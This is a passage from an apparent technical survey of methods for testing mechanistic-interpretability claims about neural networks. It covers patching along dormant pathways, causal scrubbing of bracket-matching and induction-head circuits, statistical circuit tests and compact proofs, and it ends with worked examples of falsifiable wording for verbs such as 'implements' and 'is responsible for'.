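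The definition rules out these cases. If the base and source are the same input, patching changes nothing, so the network must already give the right answer for the condition to hold. A test that uses only pairs of different inputs omits this check. The results for untrained networks therefore show that a high IIA isn't enough to establish causal abstraction. The theorem is the more serious objection, because it applies to networks that do solve the task.

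### Patching through a dormant pathway

The matching outputs can also mislead when the map is linear. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examine patches along a single direction v in a component's activations. They replace the base run's value along v with the source run's value:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{base}})\,v$$

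Here p is the component of the activations along v, and this is the formula for distributed alignment search with a single coordinate. The patch can change the output only if the activations along v differ between the two runs and later parts of the network respond to v. A direction can meet both requirements by combining two unrelated directions, one along which the activations differ between the runs but have no effect on the output, and another along which they are the same in both runs but would affect the output if changed.

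Suppose a component has two neurons. The first is 4 on the source input and 0 on the base input, but it has no effect on anything later in the network. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 on both inputs.

| What we copy from the source | First neuron | Second neuron | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | no |
| the first neuron | 4 | 0 | no |
| the second neuron | 0 | 0 | no |
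| both neurons | 4 | 0 | no |
| the diagonal between them | 2 | 2 | yes |

Patching along the diagonal divides the difference of 4 equally between the two neurons. The second neuron goes to 2, a value it has in neither run, and activates a pathway that was dormant in both. If the new output happens to match the algorithm's prediction, the intervention counts as a success, even though the component plays no part in the ordinary computation.

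Makelov and colleagues argue that this is likely inside a transformer's perceptrons, because many directions in a perceptron's hidden activations have no effect on its output. On the Mary-and-John task, distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in a perceptron layer that contributes almost nothing to Wang and colleagues' circuit. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the same information that further experiments supported, and they consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. They still accept patching along directions, but want more evidence than a changed output.

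They also connect the problem to editing facts. Changing a perceptron's weights to insert a fact is approximately equivalent to patching along one direction, so an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway even if the layer never stored the fact. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits often succeed in layers where causal tracing had found little.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so the method can reject explanations that Makelov's team would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. But they credit the examples with moving the field forward. Geiger is listed as an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper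 that the reply criticises.

A direction can have an ineffective part without being illusory. Suppose the second neuron in the example is 3 on the source input instead of 0. Patching along the diagonal now sets both neurons to 3.5. Half of the direction still has no effect, but the second neuron now carries the information, and copying it alone changes the output, whereas in the original example this did nothing. A researcher can therefore remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch again. If the effect disappears, the original patching result no longer supports "implements".

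### Restrictions on the alignment map

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. The training history of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps, provides some support. The most flexible non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as evidence for linear encoding, but say they can't justify the inference formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

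Linear maps can also miss real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by encoding each symbol in the direction of the activations and its position in their size. They knew of no non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though they cite two 2026 studies of more complex shapes in models' activations and expect researchers to have to deal with them. Geiger and colleagues worry that requiring linearity would exclude meaningful structure, and would treat the choice of units as a hypothesis to test. Requiring linearity also doesn't prevent the dormant-pathway problem, which can arise even with a single direction.

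Held-out inputs provide a stronger check when they differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. In the main Pythia experiments, Sutter's team tested the maps on new sentences that could contain names from the training set. When they used entirely new names with the 410-million-parameter model, the non-linear map no longer matched the untrained network, apparently because it had relied on the particular names in the training set. On the trained network, the non-linear map still matched perfectly and the linear map scored fairly well. Testing on new names can expose this sort of memorisation, but it can't identify which of several maps that generalise reflects the network's own method.

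Another option is to prefer simpler maps and report how complex a map each score requires. As the Pythia model trained, progressively simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect score. A table of best scores would not show this. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who use probes have faced the same trade-off for years without agreeing on how to balance accuracy against complexity. A rule that favours simple maps also assumes that networks use simple encodings.

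Control networks need no such assumption. A researcher can train the same type of map on a network with random weights, or on one known to use a different algorithm, and compare the scores. If the control scores equally well, the score is no evidence of what the trained network has learned. In the And-Or experiment, this comparison would have revealed the problem with the non-linear maps straight away. A good control is harder to find for a large language model, because it is difficult to train a second model that does the same task by a different, known method. Arora and colleagues use another control, adapted from work on probes, that measures how well a method can memorise arbitrary answers.

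### Whether a trivial match is still an implementation

Philosophers debated a version of this problem long before it came up for neural networks. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states, the requirement is trivial to meet. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard read Sutter's theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because it applies to definitions that already include causal structure.

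They nevertheless defend the definition. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system under some translation in a stated class. Even if the class includes every translation, a match shows how to control the system. Every change to the algorithm corresponds to an operation on the network that has the predicted result, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. They argue that this is a complete explanation for anyone whose standard for causal explanation is control.

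Their example shows how little this can require. In a circuit for hierarchical equality, one part compares the first pair but has no effect on the output, while another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part compares the second pair. If we allow complicated enough operations, the circuit still implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. To set the first comparison to "same", we have to change the idle part and rewire the other so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard agree that something is wrong with saying the circuit implements it, but they think the problem is that the claim explains little, not that it is false.

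They also expect a good explanation to predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces has learned the general algorithm, she should be able to compare pairs of arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. If she can't, she has learned something narrower. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on variants of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. An unrestricted map doesn't help make such predictions if the match depends on a lookup table for inputs already seen.

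Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that Sutter's team found the complicated maps strikingly difficult to learn. This was true for one hierarchical equality algorithm, which copies the first shape and scored about 50% with every type of map. But for the algorithms that compare shapes, the non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. So the difficulty of learning a map doesn't reliably rule out trivial matches.

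The two sides disagree more about what "implements" should mean than about the mathematics. Under the minimal definition, almost no experiment on a network that solves its task could refute the claim, so the claim adds little to the fact that the network gives the right answers. Most readers of an interpretability paper will expect "implements" to describe how the network gets them. To use the word that way, the writer has to name the class of maps and predict what will happen on inputs that weren't used to find the alignment. If a researcher learns a linear map for the adding network using numbers below 10, patching the site should still shift the total by the predicted amount when the numbers are in the twenties. If the score on these larger numbers falls to that of an idle site, the claim that the network implements "a + b, then c" under that map is false for them, even though the network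 may still add correctly.

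## Testing a whole circuit account: causal scrubbing, statistical tests and proofs

Patching one site in the adding network tests one step of an algorithm. A complete account of a circuit describes what every important part does, and usually includes the claim that most of the network doesn't matter. Each of these claims can look right even if the account as a whole is wrong, so researchers have developed ways to test the whole account at once, by swapping activations, running statistical tests, or turning the account into a proof.

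### Causal scrubbing

If a researcher is right about what information a part of a network carries, she can replace its activation with the one from any other input that has the same information, and the network should still work. If she is right that a part doesn't matter, its activation can come from any input. *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., Redwood Research, 2022) describes an algorithm that makes all the permitted swaps together.

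The researcher supplies a dataset, a measure of performance, and a diagram of the account that links each step to a part of the network. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a random input from the dataset and note the right answer.
2. For each part that the account calls important, choose another random input on which the account gives that part the same value.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, with new inputs each time.
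4. Give the parts that the account leaves out their activations from random inputs.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, record the loss, and average over many repetitions.

Suppose the account says that a site in the adding network holds a + b and that the network then adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), causal scrubbing can replace the site's activation with the one from (2, 1, 5), because a + b is 3 for both inputs. If the account is right, the network still outputs 6. If the site actually holds b + c, it now holds 6, and the network adds the value of a from a part that the account left out. Causal scrubbing runs that part on a random input, so if a is 4 in that input, the network outputs 10.

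Causal scrubbing would usually also catch an account that names a site the model does not use, whereas an interchange intervention with these two inputs would miss the error. The model would have to do the actual addition through parts that the account leaves out, and scrubbing replaces the numbers in those parts with numbers from unrelated inputs.

The result is a single number. With L for the average loss, and a deliberately broken version of the model as the baseline,

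$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

A score of 100% means the swaps didn't worsen the model's performance on average. The score can be negative or exceed 100%. An account fails if its score is well below 100%, but the method has no set cutoff.

### Accounts of bracket matching

Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. In the team's account, two heads check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The baseline was the model's loss with the labels shuffled.

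| Account | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts, a third checks the nesting | 88% |
| The same, but the two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 93% |
| The 93% account, plus where the two counting heads get their information | 88% |
| The 93% account, plus where the nesting head gets its information | 84% |
| Everything together | 72% |

The scores fall as the account becomes more detailed because each added claim permits more swaps. Testing the full account combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. A vague account with a high score may therefore be less informative about the network than a detailed one with a lower score.

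The 88% in the top row of the table shows the risk of reading these scores alone. That account was wrong about strings such as ")(()", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but start with a closing one. Such strings are so rare in the dataset that the error lowered the score by only 5 points, and nobody could have inferred the error from the score.

The baseline also makes 72% look better than it is. The scrubbed model's loss was 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of balanced strings in the data, would have a loss of 0.57, which is 87% on the same scale. The researchers replied that the scrubbed model was very confident, so its mistakes added a lot to the loss, and that it would probably beat the constant guess if they adjusted its confidence. Its accuracy of 82% supports them, since always answering "unbalanced"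 would get 74%. So the account captures something about the network, but "72% of the performance" is a poor measure of how much.

### Accounts of induction heads

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine where it attends, then copies a value from there. In the usual account of an induction head, the query at the second "Mrs" comes only from the word "Mrs" itself, the key at "Dursley" comes from an earlier head that records which word came before, and the value comes from the word "Dursley".

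*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer attention-only model, on text where induction is often useful. Giving the two induction heads activations from unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of that increase.

| Account | Query | Key | Value | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
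| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets the head match on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as looking only at the current token when forming the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The claim about the value looks nearly right on its own, but the usual account recovers barely a third of what the heads do. The researchers preferred the 86% account to the 91% one because it is more specific about the first-layer heads. They described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original induction-head paper, who guessed the usual account's score roughly correctly. Specialists evidently knew that the usual account was a simplification, but someone who reads that a head "implements induction" might not know this.

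The indirect-object circuit also did poorly under causal scrubbing. Variengien, a co-author of the original paper, found that the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when he left all the perceptrons alone, and 22% when he also restricted most of the paths through them. The original paper reported a faithfulness of 87%. He attributes the gap to two differences between the tests. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from a random input, which does more damage than replacing them with averages, as the original test did. It also tests connections, whereas the original test let any two heads in the circuit communicate.

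His results varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points around the 50% average. But he used 100 prompts, so the average should be accurate to within about 11 points. The result lowered his opinion of the circuit, though not enough for him to seriously question the paper's claims. Another researcher could reasonably read 50% as a refutation, because neither the paper nor the method had set a pass mark.

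### Wrong accounts that pass

A false account can pass causal scrubbing because its errors cancel. For example, a network that should output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1 might instead return the first bit, which is right half the time. To test the false account that the network returns the second bit, causal scrubbing swaps in inputs with the same second bit and a random first bit. The network's answers are then random but still right half the time, so the false account recovers 100% of the performance.

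Comparing the two networks input by input would reveal the error. On input 00, the intact network is always right, while the scrubbed one is right only half the time. Redwood Research prefers averages because it doesn't want to require an account to explain every random fluctuation in the output. Averaging is reasonable if the claim is about average performance, but it makes passing the test weaker evidence for a claim about the mechanism.

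Swaps can also give the network information that it doesn't have. For example, a game might have equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each with two possible answers. An easy question earns 2 points if answered correctly and loses 1 if not, a hard question earns 10 or loses 20, and "I don't know" scores nothing. A network that knows none of the answers should guess on easy questions and pass on hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points. Under a false account in which the network knows the answers to the hard questions, causal scrubbing will often replace a hard question with an easy one for which the network's guess happens to be the right answer to the hard one. The average rises to about 2.6 points. So a score far above the intact network's also counts against an account, and a smaller gain of this kind could hide a loss elsewhere.

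Some omissions go undetected. In the four-head model, an account that mentions only A and D passes, because the backup head, B, writes 0 on both clean and corrupted inputs and C adds at most 0.1. Leaving out a head that opposes the right answer can also hide another omission, as in a faithfulness test.

An account in which every detail of every part of the network matters permits no swaps, so it always scores 100%. The method also can't show which of two features a part detects if they always occur together in the dataset.

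One proposed remedy is to let a critic add detail to an account and see whether the score changes. If it does, the account left out something that matters. A critic would have helped in one of the bracket experiments, where the researchers split the nesting head's input into several parts, each from a different random string. The score rose from 77% to 84% because mixing the strings had diluted signals that were misleading the network, even though a more detailed claim should have been harder to satisfy. A critic could have insisted that the parts come from the same string. The researchers had not worked out how to handle a critic whose diagram of the network is incompatible with the original one.

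One of the method's developers later wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an account basically correct if it scored 95%, but was unsure what to make of the lower scores. He came to see the main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade the team to stop working on it. He thought that others hadn't adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. A commenter replied that an account of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up well, so the method does not reject everything.

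### How causal scrubbing differs from causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing in terms of causal abstraction. Both approaches copy activations between runs, but an account can pass either test and fail the other.

Unlike interchange interventions, causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should change nothing if the account is correct. An account on which every part just stores whatever it receives therefore passes causal scrubbing, but it would fail under interchange interventions because it never predicts the right answer.

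On the other hand, causal scrubbing can be stricter than ordinary patching because it gives each route through the network its own copy of the input. Suppose the input feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both feed the output. Causal scrubbing can run each of the three routes on a different input. Ordinary patching of B and C can mix only two inputs at the output, so it may miss an error that appears only when all three routes carry different inputs. Causal scrubbing takes more computing time, however, since the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the account.

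Both methods usually compare only final outputs, so an account can include an invented step without penalty, provided the step doesn't affect the output. Full causal abstraction also requires the intermediate values to match.

### Statistical tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) translates the idea of a circuit into statements that a statistical test can reject. The tests need a circuit, the full model, a set of prompts and a metric, but not an account of what each part computes. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the researcher assumes is true until the data provide strong enough evidence against it.

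| Property | Null hypothesis | What counts against the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a prompt | rejecting the null |
| Independence | With the circuit disabled, the output of the remaining parts is unrelated to the full model's output | rejecting the null |
| Minimality | Removing this connection matters no more than removing one that was added to the circuit at random | failing to reject the null for any connection |

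These properties resemble the faithfulness, completeness and minimality criteria that Wang's team used, but each now has a decision rule. In the four-head model, the independence test would detect the backup that causal scrubbing missed. With A and D disabled, B and C still write 2.5 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. They therefore carry information about the full model's answer, so the circuit of A and D fails the test.

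It would also fail the equivalence test, which is less reasonable. The circuit scores 3.9 where the full model scores 4.0, so the model does better on every clean prompt, but only slightly. A win rate measures how consistently two scores differ but not by how much, so it needs an effect size alongside it.

A circuit can also pass the equivalence or independence test because there are too few prompts, just as head C could seem uninvolved on 20 prompts. A circuit that the model beats on 13 of 20 prompts passes a test for exactly equal chances, but one that it beats on 130 of 200, the same proportion, clearly fails. Too few prompts can instead make a circuit fail the minimality test, because a researcher may be unable to show that a useful connection matters.

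Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The circuits that researchers had built into a network by hand satisfied the tests' criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers satisfied them to varying degrees. The Docstring circuit, which predicts argument names in the documentation of Python functions, passed the minimality test. For two circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model. This counts against the claim that every connection in those two circuits is needed, although the rest of each circuit may be sound.

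They also offer more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with randomly chosen ones and can show that it is better than chance even when it falls short of the ideal. But beating random circuits is a low standard, and it doesn't show that the model uses the circuit. In the four-head model, B and D together score 3.3, which is higher than the scores of four of the other five pairs, although B writes nothing in the intact model.

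### Compact proofs

A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including those that a test on a sample of prompts leaves out. In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed using a mechanistic account to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, and judging the account by how good the proof is.

The researcher starts from the model's weights and a task with a definite right answer for every input, and proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy. In the proof, she uses the account to decide which calculations she can summarise, and assumes the worst case for everything the account doesn't explain. She also measures the proof's length, for example by the computing time needed to check it. The account does badly if the bound is far below the true accuracy, or if checking the proof takes about as long as running the model on every input.

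Running a model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works. For a model that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, this takes about 16.8 million runs. If one attention head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output, a proof can instead check how much more strongly the head attends to the larger number in each of a few thousand pairs, and how reliably it copies.

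A variant of the four-head model shows how missing knowledge weakens a bound. Suppose A writes at least 2.8 on every input in the set, and the researcher knows only that each of the other three heads never writes less than −0.3. The lowest score she can guarantee is 2.8 − 0.9 = 1.9, which is below the pass mark of 2.0, so her proof fails even if the three heads never reach their lowest values on the same input. If she then learns that C and D never sum to less than zero, the guaranteed score rises to 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5, which proves that the behaviour is present on every input in the set.

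Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number, using 102 strategies for building proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave tighter bounds. As in the four-head example, the main obstacle was that small unexplained errors with no evident pattern add up when a proof must allow for the worst case of each one.

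Unlike causal scrubbing, a valid proof can't overstate a model's score. Errors can't cancel and make an account look better unless the researcher proves that they cancel. But a true bound doesn't show that every statement in the account is true, because the proof may not rely on all of them. If a proof fails, the account may be wrong, incomplete, or right but hard to turn into a proof.

### Rival accounts of group-operation networks

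Proofs have helped to compare competing explanations of networks with one hidden layer that researchers trained to combine two elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another gives a third.

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues argued that such networks represent the elements as matrices and in effect multiply them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task instead sort elements into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks defined by a smaller group inside the larger one. Both teams supported their accounts with experiments on trained networks, so a reader could have found either convincing.

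Wilson Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross then found structure in the networks that neither account had described, and combined parts of both into a more complete explanation. For the group of 120 rearrangements, a proof based on this explanation took about a third as long to check as trying every pair. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't obtain any useful bound on accuracy from the earlier explanations alone.

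This is good evidence that the earlier accounts left out something that matters to performance. It doesn't show that their claims were false, and the new account kept some of them. The 45% figure also limits what one can say about these networks in general. For the other 55%, the explanation might not apply, or it might apply with errors too large for the proof to succeed. So the claim "Networks trained on this task implement this algorithm" would go beyond the evidence, though it is well supported for many of them.

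### Model size and newer guarantees

A computer can easily check all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, so the shorter proof is useful only as a test of the explanation. Such proofs are not remotely practical for language models. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁷⁰ prompts of 15 tokens. It also has many more unexplained parts whose worst cases would add up, and most text has no single correct next word for a proof to refer to. A restricted task such as the Mary-and-John sentences would avoid only the last of these problems.

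In 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan used neural-network verifiers, programs that prove statements about a network's output over a continuous range of inputs, to find circuits with guarantees in image-recognition networks. They can prove that a circuit agrees with the full network, to within a stated tolerance, for every small change to a given image, rather than only checking it on a sample of images. They can also prove agreement across a range of replacement values for the parts outside the circuit. This addresses one reason why circuits pass under one ablation and fail under another. The proofs don't establish what the circuit computes, and verifiers still become impractical as networks grow.

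### Which verbs the tests support

The methods give evidence for different verbs, and a pass on one of them can't stand in for the others:

| Result | Verb it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High score under causal scrubbing | the parts "account for" this share of the performance on this data, using the stated information | backups, cancelling errors, how each step works inside |
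| No difference found by a sensitive equivalence test | the circuit "is sufficient" when isolated | which algorithm it uses, whether another circuit would do |
| No dependence found by a sensitive independence test | the circuit "is responsible for" the behaviour, in the sense that the rest can't produce it alone | whether a smaller circuit would be enough |
| Every connection passes minimality | each connection "contributes to" the circuit's output | the size of each contribution |
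| Short proof with a tight bound | the mechanism "guarantees" at least this accuracy on every input in the set | claims in the account that the proof doesn't use |

"Implements" needs the most evidence. Causal scrubbing supports it only for the steps the account spells out, and supports it more strongly if interchange interventions on those steps also change the output as predicted. A compact proof supports it to the extent that the proof depends on those steps and becomes longer or weaker without them. The statistical tests can't support it, because they don't check what a part computes.

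## Writing a circuit claim that some result would refute

A researcher can run all of these tests and still report them in a sentence that no result could contradict. Several groups have therefore proposed rules for what a paper should state when it uses a causal verb.

Before most circuit research was published, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that interpretability relied too heavily on intuition, and called for claims that experiments could falsify. Their examples came from earlier methods, such as maps of the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field to include only explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace a chain of causes, and are falsifiable. The paper explains the first three requirements at some length but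 not the fourth, so its definition doesn't show how to make "head H is involved in the task" falsifiable.

### What the reporting rules would change

Suppose a paper says that "head H is responsible for choosing the right name" and supports this with one patching experiment on Mary-and-John sentences. Joshi and colleagues would have the author complete a checklist of seven items:

1. Name the estimand.
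2. Give the rung of the method.
3. Give the rung that the claim requires.
4. If the claim is on the higher rung, run a stronger experiment or choose a weaker verb.
5. List the alternatives that the evidence doesn't rule out.
6. Say what was varied to check the result, such as templates, random seeds or ablation methods.
7. State which models, inputs and tasks the claim covers.

The sentence might become "Patching H changes the logit difference on these sentences in GPT-2 small, though other heads may have the same effect." This is more accurate than the original, but it would be true of nearly any head. None of the seven items requires the claim to specify a minimum effect or a result that would refute it. The suggested replacement for "implements", "correlates with", would understate a patching result. Joshi and colleagues give better advice elsewhere, when they praise papers whose verbs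 describe what happened in the experiment instead of what the model does internally.

Lin and Liu propose a protocol with five requirements. The abstract should say whether the claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy used to identify the effect. The main text should list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each. For every core assumption, researchers should run a test, show how the conclusions would change if the assumption were false, or say what finding would count against it. In their introduction, Lin and Liu require a test of only one. Finally, researchers should discuss what would be left of their conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

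Under this protocol, the sentence about H might become "Activation patching shows that H affects the choice of name, assuming that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway." Readers can now see which assumption to dispute, but not how large the effect is. An assumption should also appear with the result of its test, as Lin and Liu's own example shows. They would have Wang and colleagues' abstract present a causal claim "under circuit completeness", although that paper reports that its circuit fails the hardest completeness tests.

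Mechanistic Validity, the website that graded the indirect-object circuit, sorts claims into tiers. Its main pages name no author. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* describes five tiers, each of which includes the requirements of those before it:

| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposed | a testable claim and at least one measurement, but no causal evidence |
| Causally suggestive | removing the component changes the behaviour more than removing the same number of random components |
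| Mechanistically supported | the component is also sufficient, affects this task much more than others, and does so consistently |
| Triangulated | methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new prompts or another model size |
| Validated (within scope) | researchers know what every component does, and have confirmed a new numerical prediction |

A claim can also be "underdetermined" if the evidence fits two accounts about equally well, or "disconfirmed" if a prediction failed or the result turned out to be an artefact. For example, the site rates the Docstring circuit as underdetermined because the patching results don't show whether the circuit tracks variable names or copies from a fixed position.

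The site uses "involved" for causally suggestive claims and "specifically and sufficiently responsible" for mechanistically supported ones. Under this usage, the claim that head H "is involved in" a behavior is false if random heads matter as much as H. With only one patching experiment and no random control, the claim about H would still be in the lowest tier.

The Mechanistic Validity site doesn't apply its rules consistently. *Verdicts* requires an ablation for the causally suggestive tier, but *How to Write a Verdict Statement* gives that rating, pending some baselines, to a perceptron layer that nobody has ablated. *How to Audit a Claim* lists "causally implements" and "is necessary and sufficient for" as wording for the same kind of evidence. By contrast, *Interpretive Validity* requires interchange interventions, with a stated causal model, before an author can say a head implements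 a step of an algorithm. This stricter rule is closer to causal abstraction as Geiger and colleagues define it.

Other proposals focus on controls. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* recommends "unit tests" for circuit claims. A proposed mechanism should survive irrelevant changes of wording, fail on matched prompts where it shouldn't apply, leave other abilities intact, and outperform simple alternatives. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested three kinds of evidence for a claim about how a model explains itself. Each seemed to support the claim at first but failed the control designed for it. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before they generate the test data, then check it on models they haven't yet examined.

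### One refuting outcome for each verb

Lan and colleagues point out that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. It also has no standard definitions for its causal verbs. The table below combines the definitions and tests covered so far. The "weakest fair reading" is the least an ordinary reader could reasonably take the verb to mean. H is a single component, S is a set of components, and "reliably" means the whole confidence interval is on one side of the stated value.

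| Verb | Weakest fair reading | Quantity to report | Experiment | Refuting outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is involved in" | silencing H changes the metric by at least a stated minimum | total effect of H and of random components of the same kind | ablate H with the others free to respond | the effect is reliably smaller than the minimum, or random components do as much |
| "contributes to" | H moves the metric in a stated direction by at least a stated amount | direct or total effect, with its sign | ablate H with the others frozen (direct) or free (total) | the effect is reliably smaller, or has the opposite sign |
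| "mediates" | part of the effect of an input change passes through H | share of the gap between clean and corrupted runs | patch H from one run into the other | the share is reliably below a stated minimum |
| "encodes" | H carries the information and the model uses it | probe accuracy, and the effects of removing and swapping the information | train a probe, then ablate and patch what it finds | the probe does no better than a control, or the interventions have no effect |
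| "is necessary for" | without S, the behaviour falls below a pass mark | score without S | ablate S | the score stays at or above the mark |
| "is sufficient for" | with S isolated, or restored, the behaviour reaches the mark | score, and which of the two tests produced it | ablate everything else, or denoise S | the score stays below the mark |
| "is responsible for" | H is the main cause | effect of H and of every rival | ablate each component of the same kind | a rival has at least as large an effect |
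| "the circuit for" | no substantially different circuit passes the same tests | number of circuits that pass, and their overlap | repeat the search while penalising reused connections | a largely different circuit also passes |
| "implements" | the parts hold the algorithm's intermediate values, and later parts use them | interchange intervention accuracy, class of maps, control score | interchange interventions on inputs not used to find the alignment | accuracy is below a stated minimum or no better than the control's |

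Some of these readings are open to dispute. Under Joshi and colleagues' checklist, a probe alone would be enough to support "encodes". The stricter reading comes from three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt from Harding: the activations carry information about a property, the model uses that information, and a researcher can patch the information in to make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. For "is responsible for", Mechanistic Validity also requires sufficiency and specificity. An author can choose a different reading as long as the paper states it.

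A refuting outcome must also be specific. In Mechanistic Validity, *Construct Validity* requires a metric, a threshold and a dataset, and *Criterion C1* adds that the researcher must commit to them before collecting the data. *Criterion C1* rejects "not significantly different from baseline" as a refuting outcome because the phrase contains no number. It also warns against defining a circuit as whatever components pass the test, because the researcher can then respond to a failed test by adding components to satisfy the definition again.

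### Three rewritten sentences

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has picked head H in an exploratory sweep of a model with 144 heads. She fixes her thresholds and then generates 1,000 new Mary-and-John sentences. On these sentences, the intact model has a mean logit difference of 4.0 and scores the right name above the wrong one 99% of the time. To silence H, she replaces its output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names.

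She first wants to write "Head H is involved in choosing the right name." A version that could fail is:

> Silencing H while letting the other heads' outputs change in response lowered the mean logit difference by 0.6, from 4.0 to 3.4, on 1,000 new Mary-and-John sentences (90% confidence interval 0.5 to 0.7). Three of the other 143 heads had a larger effect. We had required a change of at least 0.2 and no more than seven heads with a larger effect. An interval entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, or eight or more heads with larger effects, would have refuted the claim.

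An interval from 0.1 to 0.3 would have neither supported nor refuted the claim, and she would have needed to test more sentences. An abstract can say "silencing H lowers the logit difference by 15% on Mary-and-John sentences" and leave the rest to the main text.

"Head H contributes to the right answer" needs an amount and a measure:

> H directly contributed 1.4 (90% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.6) of the logit difference of 4.0, or 35%. We measured this on the same sentences by silencing H while holding all other components at their normal values. We had predicted at least 1.0, and an interval entirely below 1.0 would have refuted the claim.

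Without the word "directly", a reader might expect deleting H to lower the score by 1.4, when the actual drop is 0.6.

The third sentence is "Head H is responsible for the model's choice of the right name." She decides that "responsible" will mean that the model can't do the task without H, that no other head matters as much, and that H isn't equally important for other tasks:

> We call H responsible if three conditions hold. Silencing H must reduce the share of these sentences on which the right name scores higher than the wrong one from 99% to below 60% (chance is 50%). Silencing any other single head must leave that share above 60%. Silencing H must also lower accuracy on subject–verb agreement by less than 2 percentage points. The claim is false if any condition fails. With H silenced, the right name still scored higher on 96% of sentences, so H is not responsible in this sense.

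H therefore passes the tests for "is involved in" and "contributes to" but fails the one for "is responsible for". She could instead write that H directly supplies about a third of the score but that the model can do the task without it. If she had defined "responsible" as "has the largest direct effect", H might have passed, so she has to choose the definition before she sees the results.

The condition about subject–verb agreement is a fairly weak test of specificity, because agreement might just be harder to disrupt than the choice of name. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends double dissociation, a stricter test from the study of brain damage. The researcher would also have to find a second head whose removal harms agreement but not the choice of name. Together, the two results would show that removing a single head can disrupt either task, and that neither head is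 needed for both.

### Objections to stricter claims

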